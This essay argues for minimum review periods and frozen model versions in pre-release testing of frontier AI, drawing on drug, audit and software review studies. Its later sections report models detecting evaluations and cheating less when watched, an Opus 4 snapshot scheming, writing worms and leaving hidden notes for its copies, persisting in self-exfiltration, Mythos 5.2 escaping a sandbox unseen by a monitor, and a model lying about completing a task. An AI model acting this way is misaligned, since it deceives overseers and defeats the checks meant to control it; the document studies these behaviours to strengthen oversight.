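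Lambert, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Audit time pressure and earnings quality*, found that the quality of reported earnings fell after US securities regulators twice shortened the deadline for companies' annual reports. They read this as a sign of worse audits. Earnings quality fell only at companies where a new deadline had actually cut the days between the end of the financial year and the audit report. The effect was stronger among the smaller affected companies, and stronger after the first cut than after the second. Earnings quality is an indirect measure of audit quality, because a rushed finance department could also lower it.

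*The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) analysed two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, written under the Personal Software Process, a training method in which developers log their time and every defect they find. Developers who reviewed faster removed a smaller share of the defects, even after the analysis accounted for differences in ability. Those who kept to the recommended rate of 200 lines of code an hour or fewer found nearly two-thirds of the defects in design reviews and more than half in code reviews.

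These developers were checking their own small programs for ordinary mistakes, and later testing could show roughly how many they had missed. Nobody has a comparable count of the flaws in a frontier model. The study supports the modest claim that reviewers are less accurate when they read faster. This is most relevant to the parts of a model review where people read transcripts.

### How haste lowers quality

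Hurried reviewers tend to shorten the slow work that needs other people. Carpenter and colleagues found that after the deadlines took effect, new drugs were significantly less likely to go before an advisory committee, the panel of outside experts that the FDA consults on difficult cases. FDA staff told government inspectors in 2003 that at the end of a review they rushed to finalise labels, where doctors learn about a drug's dangers. In Lambert and colleagues' survey of 32 retired audit partners, the problems under time pressure were in complex valuations, such as those of derivatives and pensions, and in settling corrections with the client. With GPT-6 Astra, AISI finished its simpler tests but had to leave out the long tasks with tools.

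Time pressure can also make reviewers more willing to accept the account of the party they are reviewing. Bhaskar, Hopkins and Schroeder (2018), in *An Investigation of Auditors' Judgments when Companies Release Earnings before Audit Completion*, tested this in an experiment with 114 auditors, mostly partners, with a median of 17 years' experience. Each auditor read about a company whose managers had made an aggressive tax estimate, then judged whether to require a correction. The company had already announced its annual earnings in one version of the case and had only drafted the announcement in the other.

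The auditors were significantly more likely to accept the estimate when the earnings were already public. The estimate was the same in both versions, so harder cases running later cannot explain the difference, as they might in the drug studies. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute it to motivated reasoning, in which people examine evidence less critically when it supports a conclusion they prefer. The bias appeared to be unintentional, so instructing reviewers to be objective may not help much.

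The effect was smaller when a strong audit committee, the board members who oversee the audit, took an active part in accounting questions and talked to the auditors. It was also smaller among auditors who identified closely with their profession. Both findings suggest that reviewers resist a fixed date better when somebody other than the client backs them.

The situation in the experiment is common. About 70 per cent of US public companies announce their annual earnings before the audit report is issued, on average 16 days before. Before 2004, about three-quarters announced on or after the date of the report. New auditing standards then made audits about 16 days longer, but most companies kept their usual announcement dates. OpenAI's leaders likewise chose GPT-4o's launch date before its week of testing began.

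When time runs out, the default outcome applies. The patent office presumes that an application is valid, so an examiner who finds no reason to reject it in the allotted hours is expected to grant it. Drug regulators have no such presumption, but Cohen and colleagues give several reasons why haste still favours approval. Approvals are easy to count and bring public credit, while nobody sees the harm a rejection prevented. A rejection meets immediate resistance from the company and perhaps from patients, whereas the side effects of a bad approval may take years to appear.

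Rushing one review can also make a reviewer's other reviews worse. When the securities rules shortened deadlines for larger companies and lengthened their audits, audit firms moved staff onto those audits to meet the deadlines. *Unexpected Consequences*, a study of companies that the rules did not cover, reports negative effects on those whose auditor also had many of the larger companies as clients. The few organisations that test frontier models for several developers could have the same problem if two launches coincide.

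### From a regulator's deadline to a launch date

A regulator's deadline and a launch date both limit a reviewer's time. But if the FDA misses its deadline, the company still can't sell the drug, whereas a developer can usually release a model even if a contracted reviewer hasn't finished by launch day. The developer also picks the launch date, so it decides how much scrutiny it will get. This makes the audit experiment a closer match than the drug studies, because its client had also made a public commitment before the reviewers finished.

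The default works differently for outside reviewers of AI models, who don't approve anything. They can decline to give a verdict more easily than a patent examiner can, as Apollo did with Claude Opus 4.6. The bias towards approval therefore most affects the developer's internal reviewers and the executives who decide on release, who may come to treat a missing outside assessment as a sign that there is no problem.

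The numbers do not carry over to model evaluations, where software does much of the work. The 20 per cent rise in adverse effects comes from reviews in which officials read applications of up to 100,000 pages. Expert judgement, unfamiliar experiments and arguments over a correction should still be the first parts of a review to suffer under time pressure.

None of these studies tested a guaranteed minimum. The patent and software results suggest that more time per case would help, and the audit results suggest that reviewers should finish before the developer announces a launch. But drug approvals still bunched at the deadline when it moved from month twelve to month ten, so reviewers given thirty days may well plan to finish on the thirtieth and hurry at the end. Cohen and colleagues propose a "holding tank" for drugs approved in a rush, where regulators would review them again after the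 busy period and before final clearance. For a model, that would mean leaving some time between the reviewers' last test and the release decision.

### When extra time is wasted

Extra time does not improve a review if the reviewer already had enough. Carpenter and colleagues give the example of a university that limits professors to 30 minutes for grading a paper, which would not affect those who already took 15. In a study of actual audits, Lambert and colleagues found no loss of quality where the new deadline had not shortened the audit.

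Fast reviews can still be careful. In Downing's data, drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had significantly fewer safety events, according to Pharmacy Times. The most likely reason is that straightforward drugs go through quickly, which would be an argument against giving every product the same long review.

Some dangers may also be undetectable before release, however long the review. Schick and colleagues concluded that the later safety problems in their sample did not seem discernible from the information available during the FDA's review. A rare side effect may appear only after many thousands of people have taken a drug, and some of a model's faults may appear only in very wide use. But their finding covers information that is easy to quantify, such as the size of a clinical trial. It is weak evidence of what a reviewer might have found by running a new experiment, which an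 AI reviewer with access to the model can do and a drug reviewer reading a file generally cannot.

Delaying a drug can also harm patients. The Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, argues that a strict FDA can deprive patients of helpful treatments and lead companies to develop fewer new drugs. Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed December reviews caused between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year in the United States and Europe, but they could not measure the benefits to patients who got the drugs. They write that if regulators are usually too cautious, a laxer review could even leave the public better off. They add that this would justify looser standards all year, but could hardly justify loosening them only before a holiday.

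The harm from delaying an AI model depends on what customers would use in the meantime. Most would use the previous model for a few more weeks, which is a smaller loss than going without the only treatment for a disease. A model that finds security flaws before attackers do is a harder case, since every week of delay leaves some of those flaws unfixed.

Time spent on review can also save time later. *Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost* (2016) draws on data from Personal Software Process courses, in which design reviews caught 53 per cent of the defects introduced during design. A defect takes less time to fix before other work depends on it, so the reviews added no time overall. An AI developer could expect a similar saving only if the review found faults that the developer would otherwise have had to repair after launch.

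## Choosing the length of the review period

Research on other kinds of review gives good reason not to rush, but it does not show how many days the review of an AI model needs. Two published documents suggest 20 business days, or four weeks.

### The published figure of 20 business days

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI, 2025) requires signatories to give evaluation teams enough time to design or adapt their tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. The time needed depends on the risk, the evaluation method and how new that method is. The Code gives the example that "at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks" and evaluation methods. Systemic risks are large-scale dangers specific to the most capable models, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control.

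The 20-day figure is only an example, so a developer could allow less time and argue that its case needed less. The 20 days include designing the tests, which reviewers can do before they have the model, and the passage doesn't specify how many days of access to the model they should get. The list of tasks ends with analysis, so the 20 days include no time for the developer to fix what the reviewers find.

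The requirement covers both a developer's own evaluation teams and independent outside ones. A developer may go without outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that it has already fully assessed or that was on the market before the Code. The new model qualifies only if the developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm, it scores at most negligibly higher on quick benchmarks, and no known difference is likely to raise the risk materially. A developer may also go without outside evaluators if it searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint anyone qualified. It must then treat the missing assessment as a possible source of extra uncertainty.

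CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter said they assumed the Act's systemic-risk duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers.

The other document, AEF-1, is a standard for third-party evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum. The forum's founding members include METR, SecureBio, RAND and Transluce, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026). In the wording miclchen quotes from AEF-1, "at least 20 business days are often necessary" to go through the stages of an evaluation when the system is "substantially novel". AEF-1 is a private standard with no legal force of its own, but the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of it.

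Neither passage cites any data for the figure, so it is best treated as expert judgement. Evaluators know how long their work takes, but they benefit from more time. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises AEF-1 for weak rules on evaluators' independence, a problem that a longer review period would not fix.

METR's work with OpenAI suggests that twenty days is a realistic length for reviewing a new model, at least up to the first results. According to miclchen's dates, METR shared preliminary results on GPT-5 on the 17th weekday, counting the day it received its first checkpoint as day one. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later model in the same family, it shared them on the ninth.

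### Adding up the work

A developer and its reviewers can also set the length of the review period by estimating how long each stage will take. The table gives illustrative estimates, in working days, for a new model generation with new abilities and tools, and for a minor update, in which an existing model gets one more round of post-training and no new tools. The estimates assume that reviewers have written their test plan before access begins.

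| Stage | New generation | Minor update | Can overlap with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up and small trial runs | 3 | 1 | Nothing |
| Elicitation | 6 | 1 | Expert-led tests |
| Full automated runs | 4 | 2 | Expert-led tests |
| Expert-led and exploratory tests | 10 | 3 | Elicitation and automated runs |
| Analysis, transcript reading and reruns | 5 | 1 | Little |
| Developer's fix | 5 | 2 | Little |
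| Retest of the fix | 5 | 2 | Little |
| Final report and release decision | 2 | 1 | Nothing |
| **Total in sequence** | **40** | **13** | |
| **Total with overlap** | **30** | **10** | |

For the new generation, set-up takes three days and must finish before any other work starts. Engineers then spend six days on elicitation and four on the full runs, while biologists, security specialists and other experts work with the model for the same ten days. Analysis takes another five days, so the reviewers have preliminary findings on day 18, one day later than METR had them with GPT-5. If they have found nothing serious, the report and the decision take two more days, for a total of 20.

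A serious finding adds ten days, five for the fix and five for the retest, roughly as in SecureBio's review of GPT-6.2 Astra. A fault that required long retraining could take much longer to fix.

On these estimates, 20 business days are enough to find a problem in a new model but not to correct it and check the correction. The developer could guarantee 30 days, or guarantee 20 and add ten if the reviewers report a serious problem. A flat 30 days can delay the launch of a sound model by up to two weeks. Adding days only when needed avoids that delay, but it gives the developer a reason to dispute whether a problem is serious, and it means reviewers delay the launch whenever they report one that is.

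The minor update needs only ten days, or six if nothing goes wrong, because reviewers can reuse their prompts and tests. Deciding which updates are minor is difficult. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the EU Code, has developers run lighter tests, possibly automated, after each phase of post-training. It calls for a full assessment before a model goes on the market and whenever the model's capabilities, tendencies or configuration change materially.

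The Code's conditions for a "similarly safe" model are a reasonable starting point for the shorter review, although under the Code a model that meets them needs no outside evaluators. Quick capability benchmarks would not be enough on their own. GPT-6.2 Astra failed to refuse dangerous requests, and a test of biological knowledge would not have revealed that fault. The estimate for a minor update therefore keeps three days of expert-led tests, mainly of its safeguards.

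### What each extra day buys

The stage estimates cover planned work. A simple probability model helps estimate how likely reviewers are to find a flaw that nobody planned for. Suppose a team would take 40 working days on average to find a particular flaw, and that its chance of finding the flaw on any given day does not depend on how long it has been looking. The chance that it finds the flaw within T working days is then 1 − e^(−T/40).

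The last column below applies this to a review that finds nothing, assuming a 10 per cent chance before the review that the model had the flaw.

| Working days | Chance of finding the flaw if it exists | Chance that the model has the flaw after a clean review |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12% | 8.9% |
| 20 | 39% | 6.3% |
| 30 | 53% | 5.0% |
| 40 | 63% | 3.9% |
| 120 | 95% | 0.6% |

The 40-day average is illustrative. It is close to the two months that passed before GPT-4's testers found some dangerous capabilities, but one case is not enough to estimate an average.

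A five-day review that finds nothing lowers the chance of a flaw only from 10 per cent to about 9, so it should hardly change anyone's mind. Longer reviews have diminishing returns. The first 20 days give a 39 per cent chance of finding an existing flaw, and the next 20 add only 24 percentage points. Reaching 95 per cent takes 120 working days, about five and a half months, and few developers would accept that for every release.

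In practice, the chance of finding the flaw is not the same every day. If reviewers spend the first three days on set-up, the chance of finding it in a five-day review drops from 12 per cent to 5, while in a 20-day review it drops only from 39 to 35. Very short reviews are therefore worse than the table suggests.

Flaws also differ in how hard they are to find. A 20-day review would catch 98 per cent of flaws that take five days on average to find, but only 5 per cent of those that take 400. The average can also change quickly. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes a roughly 40-fold increase between model generations, from minutes to several hours, in the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak (a general way around a model's safety rules). Several hours still fit easily into any review, and the increase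 is good news about safeguards. But if the average time for some other search rose similarly, from one day to 40, the chance of success in a 20-day review would fall from almost certain to 39 per cent. A review period based on one generation of models may therefore be too short for the next.

The best length also depends on the harm at stake. Let p be the chance that the model has a serious flaw, H the harm avoided by finding it before release, and c the harm caused by one day's delay. After T days, one more day of review is justified as long as (pH/40) × e^(−T/40) is greater than c, so the best length is 40 × ln(pH/40c) days. If p is 10 per cent and H equals the harm from 1,000 days of delay, the best length is 37 working days. If H is ten times larger, it is 129 days. If H equals the harm from fewer than 400 days of delay, searching for this flaw does not justify any delay. Nobody can measure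 these quantities well, but the formula shows why two people who agree about how fast reviewers work may still want very different review periods.

### When more staff can replace time

Two teams that search independently and equally well have the same 63 per cent chance of success in 20 days as one team has in 40. This is realistic when the work is easy to divide, as when people try different jailbreaks, read different transcripts or cover different risks. The EU Code requires adequate staffing and enough computing power to run tests in parallel, as well as adequate time.

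Extra people help much less with work such as elicitation, where each step depends on the one before. In the new-generation example, hiring twice as many biologists and security specialists might halve the ten days of expert-led tests, but the review would not get shorter, because elicitation and the automated runs also take ten days. New staff have to learn how the model behaves, and a second team that uses the same tests will probably miss the same flaws. Adding reviewers also does not speed up the developer's fix.

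Even large teams have needed weeks. According to the GPT-5 system card, which miclchen quotes, Microsoft's red team had more than 70 experts and spent several weeks on several checkpoints of the model. (Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor, so this was not an independent review.)

### Fixed, scaled and task-based periods

A fixed period is the easiest to plan for and to check. Reviewers can book specialists in advance, and anyone who knows when access began and when the model was released can tell whether the developer kept its promise. But the same period will be too long for a small update or too short for a new generation of models. If every release requires 30 days of review, a developer may delay a useful safety fix to bundle it with other changes.

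Making the review period longer for more novel or capable models puts the time where it is most useful, and the wording of both the EU Code and AEF-1 supports this approach. The developer then needs a rule for deciding which models get longer reviews. METR's template suggests several signs that a model needs a new assessment, including a doubling of effective compute, new tools and new abilities on benchmarks. As an example of a measurable capability level, it gives a 50% success rate on hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours.

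Any such rule gives the developer a reason to call a new model a minor update. Simple measures can also become outdated. The Code's drafting chairs warned that the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 training operations, which covered only a handful of models when the law passed, might soon stop working as intended. It would be safer to let reviewers move a model into the category with the longer period, and to use that period whenever a model's category is in doubt.

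A task-based period ends when reviewers have finished an agreed list of tests. This rewards preparation and wastes no days, and reviewers don't lose testing time if the service breaks down halfway through. Its weakness is that it depends on the list, as the dispute over GPT-4o's one-week review showed. A developer in a hurry can agree to a short list, and no list can cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

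The three approaches work better together. The developer would guarantee 30 business days for a new generation and ten for a minor update, and would not release the model until that period had ended and reviewers had finished the agreed tests. The minimum period leaves time for unplanned exploration, and the test requirement prevents a release on day 30 with half the tests unfinished. The agreement would also need a final deadline so that a slow reviewer could not hold up a launch indefinitely. After that date, the developer could release the model but would have to publish which tests were incomplete.

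### When the model recognises the test

A longer review might add little if the model can detect that it is under review and behaves well until the review ends. In the tests behind AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends) in 96 per cent of cases. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控* (2026), reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

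A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting differently because of it. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in similar real use. The models did worse in the evaluations, the opposite of what we would expect if the objection were right. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured changed the results substantially, and true and false descriptions moved them in opposite directions.

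Other evidence is less reassuring. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's automated audits linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43 per cent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 per cent for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

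peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured the effect in one environment that tempts models to cheat. With an added line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7 per cent of runs instead of 34. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 per cent to 53. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. It fits Hsu and Arnesen's result fairly well, since the added line also told the model what the benchmark measured.

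How much this reduces the value of time depends on whether the model hides a flaw always or only sometimes. If there is an even chance that the flaw never appears in any test, the chance of finding it within 20 days in the 40-day example falls from 39 per cent to 20 per cent, and it stays below 50 per cent however long the review lasts. If the flaw instead stays hidden in a random half of the runs, finding it takes twice as long on average. Reviewers then have a 22 per cent chance of finding it within 20 days and a 78 per cent chance within 120. Fable 5.2's cheating was hidden only some of the time, and at a rate of 7 per cent, a hundred runs would almost certainly still reveal it.

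Bad behaviour also remains informative when the model recognises the test, so recognition weakens a clean result much more than a bad one. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which the model tried to attack real people unconnected to AISI's test. In simulated repeats, Mythos 5 often concluded on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

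The objection is valid for repeating the same test for six weeks, but reviewers can also use the time to vary what the model believes about its situation, as Hsu and Arnesen did, and measure how its behaviour changes. Apollo had no time for this kind of work with GPT-6 Astra.

Reviewers can also look at evidence from outside the tests. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives evaluation awareness as one reason tests of a final checkpoint are insufficient. It proposes embedded evaluators, outside reviewers who work inside the developer with employee-like access. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer must be able to make about a model, only one of which rests mainly on evaluations and red-teaming. The others are that training did not reward the model for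 subverting its developer, that the model never tried to do so in internal use, and that people would notice if it reasoned about doing so. Reviewers can begin examining records of training and internal use weeks before the final checkpoint exists, so this work need not delay the release.

### How far automation can shorten a review

Automated tools save time on some work, as OpenAI has argued. In the new-generation example, however, the full automated runs take only four of the 30 days. Even if they took no time, the review would still last 30 days because the expert-led tests would still take ten.

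To shorten the whole review, AI would have to speed up elicitation, expert work and analysis as well. It already does some of this. In the Anthropic audits that cheema describes, an automated pipeline examines each transcript with tools for reading the model's internal state, and a judge scores the result. If such tools halved the time for every stage except the developer's fix, the 30-day review would take about 18 days. A developer that wants a shorter period could support its case by publishing how long each stage took and whether slower reviewers later found anything the automated ones missed.

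For now, there is reason to be careful about relying on automated checks alone. In an AISI experiment reported by 凤凰网科技, models tried to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated computer environment, while an automated monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. This excludes the 64 per cent of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try. The monitor did catch nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

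People who review in a hurry also make mistakes. When peralice skimmed the Fable 5.2 runs that an automated grader had marked as cheating, the model's explanations were so plausible that the grader seemed wrong. A closer look showed that the grader was right, because Fable had misreported the numbers in its own code.

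## Defining the frozen model

A developer that promises not to change a model during review has to say what counts as the model. Freezing the weights is not enough, because a model with the same weights can refuse a dangerous request in one configuration and answer it in another. The developer also needs to freeze the weights' numerical precision, the system prompt, the filters, the tools, the reasoning budget and any routing between models.

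### The seven parts

Further training changes the weights, which can completely change a safety result. Anthropic tested snapshots of Claude Opus 4, which was released in May 2025, with a system prompt for a medical advice app that sold sham products. Early snapshots complied in almost every case, but the final model's rate had fallen to near that of earlier Claude models. Snapshots also differed in ability, with some doing better on tests related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and others on tests of hacking or autonomous work.

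Numerical precision is how finely the computer stores each weight and does its arithmetic. Companies lower it to make a model cheaper to run. The extra rounding tends to make the model slightly weaker, so a test on a low-precision copy can understate what the full version could do. Rounding could also make the model comply with a borderline request it would otherwise refuse, and a developer that starts rounding after the review wouldn't know whether this had happened without testing again.

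Most of the worst behaviour that Anthropic found in Opus 4 appeared only with particular system prompts. When a prompt told the model to act as a shopping assistant for the dark web, the model placed simulated orders for black-market fentanyl and searched for weapons-grade nuclear material. A developer can freeze the system prompt in its own app, but business customers write their own system prompts, so reviewers also have to try a range of prompts customers might use.

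Filters can change a result in either direction. In Anthropic's basic refusal tests, new filters blocked every harmful answer that Opus 4 had given about biology, which cut its overall rate of harmful answers from 1.57 to 1.24 per cent. Reviewers who test with the filters off can't say how the product will behave. SecureBio found that a GPT-5.5 checkpoint refused fewer dangerous requests than GPT-5.4, but the older model's score included its filters, so SecureBio couldn't draw a clear conclusion about refusals in deployment.

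Safety training that works in conversation may work less well once the model has tools. When Anthropic let Claude Opus 4.6 operate ordinary desktop software, a tester got it to put detailed instructions for making mustard gas into a spreadsheet. Some kinds of misuse seen in these trials were absent or much rarer in text-only tests. If a developer adds screen control after a review, the reviewers' refusal results may therefore not apply to the released system.

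The reasoning budget is the amount of computing a model may use to think before it answers. A larger budget makes the model more capable. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.5 Pro is the same model as GPT-5.5, running extra computing in parallel. On a test of the unwritten know-how needed to make biological weapons, GPT-5.5 scored below the expert baseline of 80 per cent, and Pro scored 81.67 per cent. A smaller budget can weaken refusals. Opus 4.6 was more likely to comply with harmful requests when Anthropic set its effort to low or turned off its extended thinking. Reviewers therefore need to test abilities with the largest budget customers can use, and refusals with the smallest.

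Some products use a router, a program that selects which of several models answers each request. OpenAI gives each model in its GPT-5.6 family safeguards suited to that model's abilities. If a product routed requests among models like these, a change to the router could send dangerous questions to a model with different safeguards, even though no model had changed.

A freeze can cover only what the developer controls. The web pages a search tool finds will change during the review, so reviewers need to save what the tools returned to tell whether a different result comes from a changed website or a changed model.

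### When the tested and released versions differed

In the most serious documented mismatch, Anthropic contracted Apollo Research to test an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 for sabotage and deception. Apollo reported that the snapshot schemed and deceived so often that Anthropic should not deploy it, even internally. The snapshot had tried to write self-propagating worms, fabricate legal documents and leave hidden notes for later copies of itself, though Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice.

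Anthropic attributed most of this to the snapshot's readiness to obey harmful system prompts. Most of Apollo's tests used a prompt telling the model to pursue a goal "at any cost". While investigating the obedience problem, Anthropic found that it had mistakenly left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. It did not think this was the only cause, and it needed several changes to its training to fix the problem.

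Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests for the final model. Similar scenarios in its own automated audits led it to believe that the final version behaved roughly like other deployed models. The mismatch mattered because Apollo's advice was about a version that customers never received. Anthropic's audits make the improvement credible, but repeating the tests that found the problem would have provided much better evidence. The final model still had a related fault. Once it believed that it had begun copying itself out of Anthropic's servers, it would generally continue, because Anthropic had added training against this only very late.

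METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 than the one released in February 2025, but the difference probably mattered little. METR ran quick experiments on autonomous work and AI research, and the checkpoint's results fell between those for GPT-4o and o1, in line with the scores OpenAI had shared with METR. OpenAI (2025) also ran a last round of automated tests on the launched model and rated its autonomy risk low. This agreement is good evidence about the abilities METR measured but no evidence about refusals, which are easier to change late in training.

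Apollo received two successive checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 but gave no formal assessment, so it had no conclusions that later changes to the model could undermine. AISI tested an early snapshot of the same model, mainly to see whether it would sabotage AI safety research. AISI found no sabotage, and the snapshot refused to help with safety research in 26 per cent of interactions, compared with 60 per cent for Opus 4.5. AISI later confirmed to Anthropic that its conclusions also appeared to fit the final model. Anthropic handled this mismatch between the tested and final models better than the one with Opus 4, because AISI made the comparison rather than Anthropic.

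The reviewers of GPT-5.5 also had more than one version. CAISI and AISI each received what OpenAI calls a representative launch checkpoint, and Apollo tested a representative checkpoint of the final model. SecureBio had two checkpoints that differed "slightly" from the deployed model, and planned to rerun its tests on the released version. Readers can't tell from these descriptions what changed. SecureBio found that the later checkpoint beat every human expert on a practical virology test, which would very likely still be true after a little more training. A short round of post-training could easily change Apollo's finding that its checkpoint lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29 per cent of samples, compared with 7 per cent for GPT-5.4.

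According to miclchen, AISI also received an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Google's outside testers worked on a February 2024 checkpoint of Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Two public rankings show much larger gaps, though they measure performance, not safety. ARC-AGI is a set of puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported that a preview of o3 scored 75.7 per cent within a spending limit, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computing power. The o3 that OpenAI released the following April scored 41 per cent at its low reasoning setting and 53 per cent at medium. At the high setting it returned answers to only 37 of 100 puzzles, too few for a reliable score.

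OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model from the preview. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) explains that OpenAI had tuned the released model for chat and other products, added the ability to read images, and offered less computing for each answer. The preview had also been trained on 75 per cent of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much each of these differences contributed to the drop. If this had been a test of dangerous abilities, it would have erred on the side of caution, because the preview was the stronger version, but it would have been no use for judging the released model's safeguards.

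In the same month, Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model, tuned for conversation, in LMArena, a site where users vote on chatbots' answers. It ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Neowin reports that the unmodified model ranked below rivals that were months old. *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, from heise online, points out that the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the name. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer and that LMArena was updating its policies.

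Meta's label was accurate, yet many users assumed that the ranking described the public model. Readers of a system card could easily make the same mistake when a result comes from "an early snapshot". A developer also has a reason to choose a flattering version for a safety review, such as one that refuses more requests than customers would tolerate.

### Testing the claim that two versions are nearly identical

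In the Financial Times's April 2025 report on OpenAI's shortened tests, a former technical employee called it bad practice to test checkpoints that the company went on developing, and OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models, according to The Decoder. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI had run its most demanding tests, which use custom data and fine-tuning, only on older and less capable models. Such models differ more from a final model than its own earlier checkpoints do.

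OpenAI's answer may well be true of most checkpoints, but it needs evidence for each model and each behaviour. Two checkpoints can have almost the same average scores and still differ on an important behaviour, as the early and final versions of Opus 4 did on harmful system prompts.

The developer would first have to disclose what training it did after the tested checkpoint and why. METR has obtained similar information before. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an "assurance checklist" about GPT-5 and says OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. Such answers depend on the developer's knowledge as well as its honesty. Anthropic, for example, didn't know at first that a dataset was missing.

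Running the same tests with the same settings on both versions would give better evidence, provided the samples were large enough. Suppose the tested checkpoint complies with 2 per cent of harmful requests and the released one with 4 per cent. With 100 requests to each, reviewers would expect two failures from the first and four from the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They would need about 1,100 requests to each version for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Automated tests can easily send that many, and Anthropic put tens of thousands of prompts to each model in its basic refusal tests for Opus 4. Expert conversations are harder to repeat. Three SecureBio scientists spent about 22 hours in total talking to the two GPT-5.5 checkpoints.

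The reviewers should choose which tests to repeat, concentrating on behaviours that the last rounds of training could have affected. They should also decide in advance how large a difference would matter, because a test that finds no significant difference may have been too small to detect one. The developer often already has some of the data. OpenAI ran automated tests on early post-trained checkpoints of GPT-4.5 and again on the launched model, so it could have supported a claim that they were nearly identical by publishing the two sets of scores side by side.

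### What developers have promised

OpenAI and Anthropic initially took different approaches to testing final versions. In its first Preparedness Framework, adopted in 2023, OpenAI promised to evaluate all its frontier models, including each time the effective compute used in training doubled. Under the framework, OpenAI could deploy only models whose post-safeguard risk score was medium or lower. The wording left some doubt about whether OpenAI had to test every final version, but a post-safeguard score means little unless the tested safeguards are close to those released with the model.

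Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for testing at intervals, with a safety buffer wide enough that a model should not cross a danger threshold before the next test. If the buffer is wide enough, leaving the final version untested matters little. The approach becomes less reliable as models approach the thresholds. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored roughly high enough on Anthropic's benchmark tasks that they could no longer easily rule out its having crossed the next threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic relied mainly on staff impressions of the model and an employee survey.

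Anthropic has tested both release candidates and earlier snapshots. For Opus 4 and Opus 4.6, it compiled the highest score any snapshot had reached in each area for decision-makers. This guards against underestimating an ability that is less apparent in a later snapshot, but many of the dangerous-capability scores published for Opus 4.6 may come from a snapshot that customers never used. In May 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance the capability frontier beyond its most capable model. Such a comparison can justify fewer capability tests, but it can't show that the new model's refusals work.

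About a week after launching GPT-4o, OpenAI (2024) promised to add time for safety testing before major launches, but it did not specify which version testers would get. OpenAI later treated GPT-5.5's results as strong proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro's and tested Pro separately where it thought the extra computing could change the risk. In June 2026, it released GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a biology model made by training GPT-5.5 further. It left out results for abilities outside biology because it considered those abilities comparable to GPT-5.5's and had given the model the same safety training.

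None of these commitments guarantees an outside reviewer the exact version that will ship.

### Why one frozen copy is not enough

For a full review, reviewers need both the exact product, to test its safeguards, and a version without those safeguards, to measure the model's abilities. They need the second version because they can't tell from a refusal whether the model could have answered.

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, showed why both measurements matter. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated dangerous knowledge from harmless-looking chemistry questions, then rewrote the questions as requests an attacker might make. GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70 to 75 per cent of the questions correctly, so a test of knowledge alone would have rated them about equally dangerous. But GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests,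 while o1 complied with fewer than 15 per cent.

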